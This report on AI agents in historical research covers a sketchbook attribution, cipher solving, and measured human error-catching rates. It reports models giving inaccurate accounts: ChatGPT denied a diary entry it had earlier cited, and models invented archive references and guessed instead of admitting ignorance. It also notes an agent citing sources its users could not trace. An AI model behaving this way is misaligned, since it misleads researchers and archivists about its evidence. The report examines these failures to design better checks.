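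With little guidance and using publicly available sources, GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to name the author of an 1808 album of drawings as Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model reached this answer. The Montreal diary of the fur trader Joseph Frobisher mentions on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. One of the album's dated drawings shows the Chaudière Falls, at present-day Ottawa, on 8 June.

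That made Chabot a good candidate, but the dates fit McGillivray and McKay equally well. Humphries gave the same question to a competing model, Claude Fable 5.2, which came up with Chabot's name in about 35 minutes but found nothing to confirm it.

GPT-6.2 Astra had also found a footnote mentioning a diary of Chabot's journey in the historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis. Cleveland State University had copies of the diary on microfilm. The model had not read the diary but predicted that it would prove the case. Humphries ordered reproductions and received about 162 handwritten pages. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot records arriving at Fort St. Joseph, on Lake Huron, writes "I made a sketch" and describes the view that appears in the Yale sketchbook.

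| Evidence | Fits Chabot | Would also fit a travelling companion |
|---|---|---|
| Frobisher's entry and the dated drawing | yes | yes |
| Dates and places in the diary | yes | yes |
| Handwriting of the diary and the captions | yes | no |
| "I made a sketch", with the same view | yes | only if the companion drew it too |

The last two rows provide most of the evidence for the attribution, which looks sound even though Humphries made the handwriting comparison himself, already knowing whose diary it was. A stricter test would have a specialist compare the captions with several travellers' handwriting without knowing which was Chabot's.

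Two people had already done most of what the model did, although Humphries had written that a person was unlikely to be able to repeat it. Humphries (2026) explains in *The Implications of Fast History* that Abe Zettek, the curator of Fort William Historical Park, wrote to him after reading the first post. Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier while preparing a museum exhibit, and Zettek later found the diary. They had put nothing online, so the model could not have copied their answer. Humphries had unknowingly started their investigation by sending the drawing of the fort to Parks Canada in January 2023.

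Their result supports the attribution, though less than completely separate evidence would. Humphries describes the two investigations as remarkably similar, so one misleading document could have misled both. Their result also shows that the sketchbook was an unsolved mystery only to people who relied on published work. Neither Humphries nor the model could have learned otherwise by searching the web.

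The model's advantage was speed. Humphries said that people could do the same search, but would have to check each of the hundreds of names mentioned in the sources, according to a Chinese summary of an interview in 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026). A Yale librarian welcomed the finding, although the university had not yet acted on it.

### How much one success can show

The diary is strong evidence about Chabot because it could easily have contradicted the hypothesis, for example by placing him in Quebec on 18 June or by being in different handwriting. The odds calculation used to compare "Hale" with "Hall" gives an idea of how much the diary adds.

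Suppose the odds that Chabot was the artist were even before anyone read the diary. Diarists leave out a great deal, so the chance that he would mention sketching that view might be only one in four if he was the artist, and one in 200 if he wasn't. The entry is then 50 times as likely if he was the artist, which raises the odds from even to 50 to 1, before counting the handwriting. These figures are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a large increase.

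None of this does much to show how often such answers are right, which a historian would want to know before trusting the next one. One success in one trial is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Getting 18 answers right out of 20 would narrow the range to between 68% and 99%.

Selection is also a problem. Suppose 100 historians each give a model one old puzzle, and only the 20 whose puzzles it solves write about it. Their readers would see 20 successes and none of the 80 failures. Humphries chose a puzzle he expected the model to fail, which counts in his favour, but a failure would have attracted far less attention than the success did.

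Zettek and Patterson's unpublished work suggests a better test. Museums, archives and editors know the answers to many historical questions but have never put those answers online. A group of these experts could give an agent 50 such questions and count the right answers, the wrong ones and the replies of "I don't know". They could also record how often the agent pointed to a document that could confirm its answer, because that was the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

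### The ciphers of autumn 2026

AI has had many more successes with ciphers. Jaff's *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (2026) reported in August that the model had taken less than a day to solve a 370-year-old cipher by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, which consists of two lines of 32 numbers. In late September, Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had helped to break two messages in Enigma, the German machine cipher of the Second World War. Seven messages reportedly remained unbroken.

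Carter Church, an AI engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking or the period, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours to solve two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, which gave the positions of French and allied troops, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Imperatrice (2026), in *Il déchiffre une lettre de 217 ans adressée à un général*, adds that the model transcribed the handwritten signs from a scan and drew on existing research.

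A cipher solution largely checks itself, because a wrong key turns the message into nonsense. For an Enigma message, anyone can set a simulator to the proposed settings, type in the message and see whether readable German comes out. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how long a message has to be for this test to work. In English, each extra letter rules out roughly eight in nine of the wrong keys that have survived so far, so

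expected number of wrong keys that still give readable text ≈ K / 9.2ⁿ

where K is the number of possible keys and n the number of letters in the message. If each letter of the alphabet simply stands for another, K is about 4 × 10²⁶. A message of 20 letters would then have about 20 million wrong solutions that read as English, and a message of 30 letters about 0.005. Beyond 30 letters, a solution that reads well from beginning to end is almost certainly right.

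The calculation assumes that the solver applies one rule strictly. Each exception, such as treating awkward symbols as blanks or assuming that the writer misspelled words, increases the number of possible keys. Even a message as short as Urquhart's can have a convincing solution if a simple rule accounts for every number in it, because there are few simple rules.

Even in a long message, a name can remain uncertain when the rest of the text is not. Old military and diplomatic ciphers often used one symbol for a whole name. If that symbol occurs only once, "General ___ will cross the river on Tuesday" makes equal sense with any general's name, and the historian has to look for the right one in other letters or army records.

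Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. He called 2026 a turning point, though he expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is less related material to help solve them. The cryptographer Cécile Pierrot and the historian Camille Desenclos were more cautious in an article for The Conversation. According to the summary in LaLIST's *Des centaines de textes historiques « déchiffrés » par l’IA* (2026), they argue that plausible solutions are now so easy to produce that people cannot properly check them all.

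Both assessments can be right. A long cipher may take minutes to confirm if the solver publishes the key and the steps, but a claimed solution whose key is missing or works only in places can take a specialist days. Church asked Tomokiyo to verify the Napoleonic letter, and the report that a specialist confirmed it comes from Church. With hundreds of solutions, few will get that attention, so it makes sense to review those with a complete key first.

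### An Enigma message with unexplained sources

One of the Enigma cases shows that a solution can be right even when it is unclear how the model reached it. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) discusses a German message of 10 July 1941 that GPT-6 Astra deciphered. Frode Weierud, who studies the history of ciphers, examined the model's logs. The model appears to have found a note he had posted on his website in July 2026 about radio messages newly found in the German Federal Archives. Some of these messages were enciphered and some were in plain text, and many were identical to messages on Weierud's own list. Breen thinks noticing this information mattered more than the codebreaking.

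The model also cited two files from the archives. The references were correct, but the files were not on Weierud's website, and he could not tell whether the model had found them in the archives' digitised holdings or somewhere else. It mentioned a private collection that he could not identify.

This does not put the solution in doubt, since it can be checked by seeing whether the settings produce German. It would be far more serious in an attribution like Chabot's. If a model reported that Chabot's diary mentioned a sketch, and nobody could find the diary, there would be no reason to believe the report. Codebreakers also have a reason to want the sources. If the model had found the same message in plain text, its task would have been much easier, and its success would be weaker evidence that it could break the next one.

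A project can prevent most of this uncertainty by having the agent save a copy of every document it uses, with the address, the archive reference and the date. The provenance record then covers the whole search, not just single values. The agent has to save the copies during the search, because an account written afterwards may be incomplete or wrong.

### Which questions suit an agent

Breen, a historian himself, proposes five conditions for a historical problem that current models can reasonably be expected to solve:

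- Experts have already identified it as a problem.
- The evidence is fully digitised and accessible.
- It suits the models' uneven strengths, such as reading many languages, advanced mathematics, or searching large collections and several specialised fields.
- Writing a purpose-built computer program would help.
- It is possible to prove or disprove a proposed solution clearly.

He considers the last the most important. The table applies the conditions to two of the cases above and to a question of interpretation.

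| Condition | Enigma message | Yale sketchbook | When did the civil rights movement begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known problem | yes | yes, to a few people | yes |
| Digitised evidence | at least in part | sketchbook yes, diary no | in part |
| Suits the models | yes | yes | for finding documents |
| A program would help | yes | little | little |
| Clear proof possible | yes | yes, with the diary | no |

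The sketchbook did not meet the second condition, but the agent still helped because a digitised footnote was enough to lead a person to the microfilm. That condition could therefore be relaxed when someone is willing to visit or write to an archive. The last condition is harder to relax. Evidence can establish what happened in South Carolina in 1947, but whether those events belong to "the movement" depends on what the historian means by the term. Aydin and colleagues note that historians may accept apparently opposed accounts as true at the same time, and that the idea of ground truth is foreign to the profession.

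Some of Breen's own experiments are easier to check than others. He used GPT-6 Astra to identify the French alchemical text behind a passage that Isaac Newton had translated freely into Latin. Anyone who reads both languages can check the match by comparing the two passages. The claim that the identification is new is less certain, as the sketchbook showed, and Breen says only that it seems to be.

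Breen also gave the model a book that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee and his associate Edward Kelley presented as a work in the language of angels. The model concluded that the book was almost entirely nonsense syllables, with no code. Breen finds this convincing, but there is no deciphered message to check it against, and a code that the model failed to recognise might also look like nonsense. The model also reported that the text became more repetitive after a certain date, and attributed this to Kelley's growing laziness. A program can confirm the change by counting repetitions, but the count would be the same if Kelley had been ill or in a hurry.

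### Wrong answers and invented references

In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT failed in several ways. She asked it for the precise publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. It named Julius Streicher as the author, although he was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After she corrected this, it pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she checked and found to be real. In a later session, it said Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another, it offered a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher.

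Waddington caught these failures because she knew the subject. A reader who didn't could have caught some of them by opening the sources and checking the title page for the author and the preface for who produced the edition. The denial of the diary entry would have been the hardest to catch, because "he never mentioned it" doesn't point the reader to anything to look up. A negative answer from a model should therefore count only as a report that it found nothing, and should come with a list of where it searched. The same tool had also led Waddington to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known about, so she has good reason to keep using it.

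In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned users of its archives that tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot can invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents. As with invented dates of birth, the format is easy to imitate, so a model can produce a plausible series and box number for a box that doesn't exist.

AI errors also create work for archivists. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* in December 2025 that about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email came from ChatGPT, some of them with invented sources. She added that it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record does not exist. A librarian can look for a printed book in the catalogues of many libraries, but an unpublished letter might be in a box that nobody has listed. Researchers can save archivists time by checking the online catalogue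 first and telling them if a reference came from a model.

### Sources that a search cannot reach

Documents that nobody has digitised never appear in an agent's results, and its report may not indicate that they exist. Chabot's diary would have been one of them without Reboul's footnote. An agent can also miss digitised documents. Aydin and colleagues show that recognition software read handwriting in the South Carolina collections poorly and left out parts of printed pages. If the software misread a name in a letter, a search for that name will miss the letter.

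These losses multiply. If an archive has digitised 30% of the letters relevant to a question, and an agent finds 80% of those, it will find 24% of all the relevant letters. If three surviving letters contradict its answer, and each has an independent 24% chance of being found, the agent will miss all three 44% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). Its failure to find contrary evidence would then be weak support for its answer.

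Running a second agent and applying Pólya's formula from proofreading would not reveal the missing letters, because neither agent has access to them. A historian can do more by reading the archive's guide to the collection, which usually describes boxes that nobody has photographed, and by asking an archivist what else might bear on the question. The agent might help the historian choose where to look by listing the people who would have known the answer and the archives that hold their papers, as GPT-6.2 Astra in effect did for Chabot.

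### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A good researcher says when the evidence is missing. Models differ widely in this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions. It then calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

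These percentages are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all the answers it gave. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 29% of all the answers it gives. If the second guesses on only 4%, it gives about two wrong answers, or 3%. The firm's test measures knowledge of facts, and an agent that can look things up may guess less often.

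The model that found Chabot's diary also has the highest of these four rates. Both results can hold because a model can search persistently for an answer and still fail to report that it hasn't found one. Humphries found GPT-6.2 Astra's work remarkably reliable, but noticed that its writing became strange and riddle-like when the evidence was incomplete or the task impossible. That may be a useful warning sign, though it is one user's impression.

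Before relying on an agent, a historian can test whether it guesses by including a few trial questions that the archive cannot answer, such as a request for the reference of a letter the historian has made up. The agent should report that it could not find the letter, and it fails the test if it gives a box number instead.

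## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Almost every check described so far ends with a person comparing a model's output with a source. People miss errors too, and researchers measured how many long before language models existed. Those older experiments still give some of the clearest catch rates, because the researchers often planted the errors and knew where all of them were.

### Reading a text for mistakes

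*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) tested 48 people on passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors. A third were misspellings, a third were errors of grammar or punctuation, and a third were correctly spelled words that made the meaning wrong, such as "moon" for "sun". The readers had ample time, at seven minutes per passage. They found and corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammar and punctuation errors, and only 39% of the errors of meaning. When an AI model makes errors that leave no visible sign in the text, they mostly resemble these errors of meaning.

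Half of the readers were aged 18 to 24 and half were 64 to 79. The older readers did as well as the younger ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, so their overall rate was 53%, compared with 66% for the younger readers.

In *Why are four eyes better than two?* (Nihei, Terashima and colleagues, 2002), 16 students in Japan each proofread ten pages containing 20 errors. On average, a student found 6.3, about a third. The students caught 39% of the errors of meaning, the same share as Shafto's readers, but only 24% of the errors within a word, such as a dropped letter or a similar-looking character. Students who read more slowly found more errors of meaning and tended to find fewer errors within words. Nihei and colleagues think that people who read for sense fill in the right word without noticing that the printed one is wrong. Shafto's readers had no such trouble with misspellings,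 so which kind of error is harder to catch may depend on the script and on how people read.

Unlike a reviewer with the manuscript on screen, these readers all lacked a source to compare the text with. Data-entry experiments are closer to the reviewer's work because the checkers had the original sheets in front of them.

### Checking typed data against the page

In *double entry*, someone types the data a second time and a computer lists every difference between the two versions. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) compared this with checking by eye and with not checking. They assigned 195 students to the three methods and had each enter 30 data sheets. Students who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked.

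Some of the errors had large effects. Two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistent a questionnaire is. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (2011), Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues planted errors among 680 entries and asked students to correct them against paper sheets. The 12 students who checked by eye left an average of 12.4 errors, while the 19 who used double entry left an average of 0.5. The poster doesn't give the number of planted errors, so readers can't calculate catch rates.

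Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, measured how often checking caught real errors in Japan's registry of kidney transplants. Typists had made 358 errors in 104,720 fields, or 0.34%. The researchers compared double entry with reading aloud, in which one person typically reads out the typed data while another follows on the original form. They tried each method with the original typist and with somebody else.

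| Method | Catch rate, same person | Catch rate, different person |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 69.0% | 88.3% |
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |

With both double entry and reading aloud, people caught about 20 percentage points more of the errors in someone else's work than in their own, probably because someone who has misread a figure once is likely to misread it again. Double entry by a different person left 42 of the 358 errors in place, while reading aloud by the original person left 215. Double entry took 74.8 hours in total, about 29% more than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud.

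These results suggest that glancing back and forth between a model's transcription and the image is an unreliable way to check it. But the data were short entries in fixed fields, mostly without context. The context in a full sentence makes it easier for a reviewer to notice that a word is wrong, but also more tempting to assume that it is right.

### Marking errors in translations

Researchers can have people recheck a translation, but they can't plant all the errors and count them, because annotators disagree about what an error is. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators news articles with translation errors already marked under the MQM scheme. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or an automatic system, and the reviewers did not know which. They could delete, change or add marks.

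In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Chinese to English and the second is for English to German. All figures are percentages of the number of marks the reviewer started with.

| Earlier marks made by | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81, 83 | 8, 6 | 11, 10 | 30, 41 |
| Another translator | 62, 67 | 13, 12 | 25, 21 | 59, 55 |
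| An automatic system | 48, 48 | 23, 28 | 29, 25 | 174, 202 |

We can use the top row to estimate roughly how much a professional misses the first time. For every 100 marks in Chinese to English, the translators kept 89 on a second look and added 30. Their first pass had found about 75% of the errors on their final list (89 of 119). For English to German the share was 69%. The true figure is higher if some of the additions were not real errors, and lower if a third look would have found more.

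The additions in the bottom row are large because the automatic systems left many errors to find. Translators starting from nothing marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems did. After review, the corrected automatic lists were about as long as the lists translators made from scratch, so few people seem to have stopped early because the automatic lists were short.

Two annotators working separately often mark different parts of a translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared separate rounds of marking on texts from the 2023 WMT campaign, which also supplied Riley and colleagues' articles. The F1 score, which is 1 if every mark by either annotator overlaps a mark by the other and 0 if none does, was 0.51. If both annotators make equally many marks, about half of each one's marks overlap a mark by the other.

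Agreement was lower when the annotators also had to choose the same type of error: 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions, 0.26 for additions and 0.19 for awkward wording. It was higher for major errors (0.45) than for minor ones (0.33). Agreement on which passages had no errors was only 0.10.

If every error the annotators marked were real, an overlap of 0.51 would mean, by Pólya's reasoning about two proofreaders, that each annotator finds about half of the errors. Some of the disagreement is surely a difference of opinion, especially about awkward wording. Even so, a translation in which one annotator finds nothing wrong may well have errors.

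Looking again also helps translators agree on which characters are wrong. When Riley and colleagues compared translators who had each worked on revised lists, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German.

### Correcting machine translations

Post-editors have to identify errors and repair them without damaging anything else. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted all of these outcomes. They took abstracts of papers on language technology that DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation had translated into French. A group of 16 experts in language technology corrected the translations, as did a group of four described in the study as translators, though it also included linguists, students and teachers of translation. The researchers then annotated 24 abstracts that both groups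 had edited.

| | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 353 | 358 |
| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left alone | 68 | 131 |
| New errors by the editor | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final text | 131 | 190 |

The experts caught 81% of the machine's errors and the translators caught 63%, counting an error as caught if the editor changed it at all, even badly. Both groups usually fixed the errors they caught (89% and 85%). Finding the errors was harder than fixing them, as with Polat and colleagues' chemical claims.

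The new errors made up a quarter of the errors that remained in the experts' texts and about a seventh of those in the translators'. Changing correct wording was risky. The experts did so 132 times and introduced an error in 33 cases, while the translators did so 75 times and introduced an error in 26. Most of the other changes replaced one correct wording with another, which gained the reader little.

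Overall, the experts removed about 63% of the errors and the translators 47%. The three translation systems are not large language models, and the best current models make fewer errors, so the shares of errors that reviewers remove and add could both be quite different for a modern draft.

In *CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 licensed English–Chinese translators worked once with an ordinary GPT-5.3 chat window and once with an interface that offers separate suggestions for accuracy, terminology, style and so on. The new interface cut their working time by 33.8% and raised two automatic quality scores. Because both conditions used AI, the experiment can't show whether post-editing is better than translating from scratch. The scores also may not reflect wrong names.

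A project can compare post-editing machine translation with translating from scratch on its own texts, using about 20 passages and two translators. Each translator post-edits ten passages and translates the other ten from scratch, with the sets swapped so that every passage is done both ways. A specialist then marks all 40 versions without knowing how they were made, and the project compares the two methods by serious errors and hours worked. Twenty passages are enough to detect only a large difference, but a small one would hardly affect the choice of method.

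### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to favour an answer already on the screen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes the largest experiment on it in this report, with 410 paid online workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose the themes that applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others saw no suggestions.

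The workers who saw suggestions moved strongly towards them. In the New York set, they also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They took between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for workers without suggestions, but they probably spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how useful the suggestions were. About 12% of answers to simple test questions were wrong with or without suggestions, so there was no sign that workers who saw suggestions had stopped understanding the task.

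Choosing themes is a matter of judgement, so agreeing with the model was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows that suggestions change people's answers, but not how often people accept a wrong one. The models also scored significantly higher when Schroeder and colleagues graded them against labels that people had chosen with the models' help. A project that makes its ground truth by correcting a model's draft will overrate that model in the same way.

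Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers would accept false error marks. In one document per language pair, they marked words as major errors that none of three translators had objected to. The reviewers left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. A few people account for much of this. The median reviewer kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one kept 78.8%. A project could plant a few false marks of its own to find out which of its reviewers are most easily led.

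In one translation project, however, the editors evidently often disregarded automatic quality scores. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) examines the project, in which two post-editors put over 6,000 English sentences from Wikipedia into French. For each sentence they saw nine machine translations, each with a score. DeepSeek-R1 ranked only fifth by average score, yet its translations were closest to the editors' final text. NLLB-3.3B ranked second, but its translations were more than twice as far from the final text.

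That is good evidence that a number beside a translation need not influence a competent editor. It is weaker evidence about whether editors anchor on the translation itself. The screen also showed the name of each system, so the editors may have learned to trust DeepSeek. The leading systems had similar average scores, so the editors had little reason to follow them. The final text resembles whichever version an editor started from, partly because that version was good and perhaps partly because the editor already had it in front of them.

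None of these experiments measured anchoring in transcription. It seems likely there too, because a reviewer who sees "Hall" typed beside a faded name can more easily read the name as "Hall". But the reviewer can check the transcript against the image, while a worker choosing themes has nothing definite to check against.

### Attention when errors are rare

It is reasonable to worry that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, although the experiments here don't establish this. A reviewer who has read thirty correct pages may stop expecting a mistake on the next one. The errors that remain would then be the ones reviewers are least likely to find.

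The transplant registry had about one error per 290 fields, and checkers who read aloud missed 40% to 60% of the errors. Their rarity might explain this, but Kawado and colleagues did not repeat the test with more frequent errors for comparison. A different person using double entry caught 88% of the same errors, which suggests that rarity matters much less when a computer compares the entries.

Nihei and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of errors that readers working alone caught in the first and second halves of the task. But the readers took only 18 minutes on average, so the result may not show how tiredness affects someone who checks a register all day.

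A project could measure how the rarity of errors affects reviewers by planting one error per ten pages in some batches and one per page in others, then comparing the catch rates. The test would need several hundred pages.

### Fluent text

Proofreaders have to read differently to catch wrong words than to catch misspellings. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, explain that a reader can reject "trcak" just by noticing that it isn't a word, but to reject "trial" in place of "trail" has to identify the word, recall its meaning and decide whether it fits the sentence.

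Their eye-tracking experiments support this. When people proofread for errors like "trcak", a word's predictability affected their reading no more than usual. It had a larger effect when they looked for errors like "trial" for "trail", which suggests that they were checking whether each word fit its context. People can therefore adapt their reading to the errors they expect. Reviewers used to older recognition software, which produced errors like "tonmunti" for "commune", may still be reading for misspellings rather than for real words that don't fit.

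Predictable words also get less scrutiny. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* gives the example of "systim", which 90.9% of readers noticed after "cosmos" but only 86.7% after "solar", where they expected "system". The difference is small and concerns a visible misspelling. It matters more for language models than its size suggests, because they produce words that are likely in context, so their errors tend to fall where readers look least closely.

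The experiments all used errors that people had planted, in texts with no source to check against. They make it very plausible that reviewers miss a model's fluent errors more often than an older program's nonsense, but they didn't measure how often reviewers catch either kind.

### Omissions

A reviewer who reads only the draft will seldom notice a missing line. It is less clear whether reviewers who can see both texts also miss omissions more often than other errors. In Almaghout and colleagues' figures, annotators agreed about omissions almost exactly as well as about mistranslations. But an omission that both annotators overlooked would not lower the agreement score, so the score can't answer the question.

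Post-editors can also create omissions. In Minder and colleagues' study, omissions were among the five most common errors in the texts the experts had edited, but not in the output of any of the three systems. The experts may have cut words while tidying sentences, or corrected other errors and left existing omissions in place.

None of the data-entry experiments helps much here, because a blank field on a form is obvious. A letter has no fixed number of sentences, so a missing one is harder to notice. For transcription, the closest thing to evidence is Sanjurjo's experience with the Havana registers, which was reported without counts.

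### Lack of the skill needed to judge

A reviewer who doesn't know the right term can't tell that the draft has the wrong one. The best evidence is the French abstracts, for which experts and translators reviewed real machine output. The machine drafts had 4.5 to 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. After review, the experts' versions had 1.6 and the translators' had 2.6. With the weakest system, eTranslation, the translators' final texts were noticeably worse, but the experts' were not.

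Other factors besides subject knowledge may explain the difference. The experts were encouraged to correct translations of their own papers, so they knew exactly what each sentence should mean. The translators may have seen some faults and left them, because translators are trained to make only necessary changes when post-editing. One group also had only four people, so a single careless editor can shift its average.

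The experts' most common errors included awkward style, over-literal wording and omissions, while the translators had more trouble with long technical noun phrases and terminology. A historian of medicine and a Latinist would probably also miss different errors in a translated medical treatise, which is a reason to have both read the difficult passages.

### Review practices and the evidence for them

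Highlighting doubtful passages has some of the strongest support. In half of Shafto's passages, bold italics marked every error, and readers corrected 83% of the errors, compared with 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. No real tool marks every error, though. If a tool highlights 60% of the errors, and the reviewer corrects 83% of those and 59% of the rest, the overall correction rate is about 73%. If the reviewer starts to skim the unmarked text and corrects only 30% of the errors there, the overall rate drops to 62%, hardly better than the 59% without highlighting. Highlighting would make the overall rate worse if the reviewer corrected less than about 23% of the unmarked errors.

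Riley and colleagues found that when translators started from automatic error marks, their final marks nearly always agreed better with the carefully revised human lists than marks made from scratch did. Starting from automatic marks also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. In an earlier experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, which Almaghout and colleagues summarise, annotators with AI help marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5. Some of the extra marks could be false ones that the annotators accepted, so the rise may overstate how many more real errors they caught.

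Retyping the text is the best-tested way to keep the draft from influencing the reviewer, but most people use a model to avoid that work. As a compromise, the reviewer can write down the names, dates and sums from the image before opening the draft, then compare them. None of these studies tested this shorter method. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from double entry and from the finding that suggestions shifted people's labels.

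In an experiment with 412 students, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) found that when students using double entry still made errors, it was because they had made the two versions match each other but not the original sheet. Sometimes this introduced a new error. Whoever resolves a difference should therefore check the original sheet each time, and Barchard and colleagues suggest giving that job to a new person.

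There is little direct evidence for reading from the source to the draft. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a researcher read the paper sheets aloud while the student followed on the screen, and an average of only 1.1 errors remained in 680 entries. In the transplant registry, people typically read the typed data aloud and followed on the form, and they missed many more errors. The direction of reading may explain part of the difference, but only seven students used the method in Johnson's experiment, and almost everything else differed too. For prose, the reason to start from the source is still that it should expose omissions, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

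In the larger experiment, reading aloud alone was faster but less accurate than double entry, and it often did much better than reading aloud with a partner. Barchard and colleagues recommend reading aloud alone or checking by eye when double entry is impossible.

*Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. For reviewers checking a model's draft, it is probably safer to get to know the source first, since reading the draft would also make its mistakes familiar.

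The eye-tracking results are consistent with checking for one kind of error at a time, and the CHORUS interface, which separates suggestions by type, saved translators time. Neither study compared checking names separately with checking everything in a single pass.

Discussing a text in pairs helps more with exact spelling than with meaning. Nihei and colleagues also had 16 pairs of students proofread together, and the pairs found 9.9 of the 20 errors on average, against 6.3 for a student alone. For errors within words, the pairs found 56%, against 24%. But two students reading separately could have found up to about 10.5 errors between them if their misses were independent, and a pair used three times as much working time as one student. Two separate readers would probably have found more errors of meaning than the pair did.

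The practice of keeping review sessions short is based on custom. Many people find that their attention fades, and breaks take little time, but the one comparison here covers less than twenty minutes of work and shows no decline. A project can set its own limit by planting the same number of errors in the text reviewed during the first and last half hour of several working days. If reviewers catch, for example, 80% of the errors in the first half hour and 55% in the last, the sessions are too long.

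## Checking with independent readings and second models

In the Japanese transplant registry, the most effective check was to compare the data with a second version typed by someone else. An AI model can now produce a second version at little cost. A project can then accept the values where the two versions agree and have a person check every disagreement against the page.

Two readings are independent only if neither reader sees the other's work, as in the blind readings of the Havana registers. A model that corrects another model's draft does not produce an independent reading, because it may carry over the draft's errors.

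### How agreement filters out errors

Suppose one reader gets a share e₁ of the fields wrong and the other a share e₂. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and both are wrong on a share e₁ × e₂ of the fields. An error goes unseen only if both readers also give the same wrong value, so

share of fields with an unseen error ≤ e₁ × e₂

If two readers independently transcribe 10,000 fields with error rates of 5% and 4%, they make 500 and 400 errors, but both are wrong on only about 20 fields. Comparing the readings may expose some of those too, for example where one reader has "Hall" and the other "Hole" but the page has "Hale". At most about 20 errors go unseen, compared with 400 in the better reading alone. A person has to check no more than about 880 fields, because the readings can differ only where at least one of them is wrong.

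### Two pairs of models and a French medical directory

In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) tried this on the *Guides Rosenwald*, a series of French medical directories. The test page, from 1887, lists 76 doctors and has about 380 fields in total, for details such as name, year of diploma, address and consulting hours. Two people transcribed it without AI and reconciled their versions to make the ground truth.

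Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL each read the page, and a research assistant fluent in French resolved the differences between the two readings. The project's researcher, who has intermediate French, did the same for readings by Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. The researcher then compared the two corrected versions and resolved the remaining differences.

| Readings compared | Word error rate before | Word error rate after | Fields a person reviewed |
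|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Qwen | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% | 70 (18%) |
| Llama and Grok | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% | 100 (26%) |
| The two corrected versions | 3.0% and 0.8% | 0.3% | 16 (4%) |

The final text was far better than the text from any single model. Producing it took 186 checks of individual fields, about half as many as checking every field once would have required.

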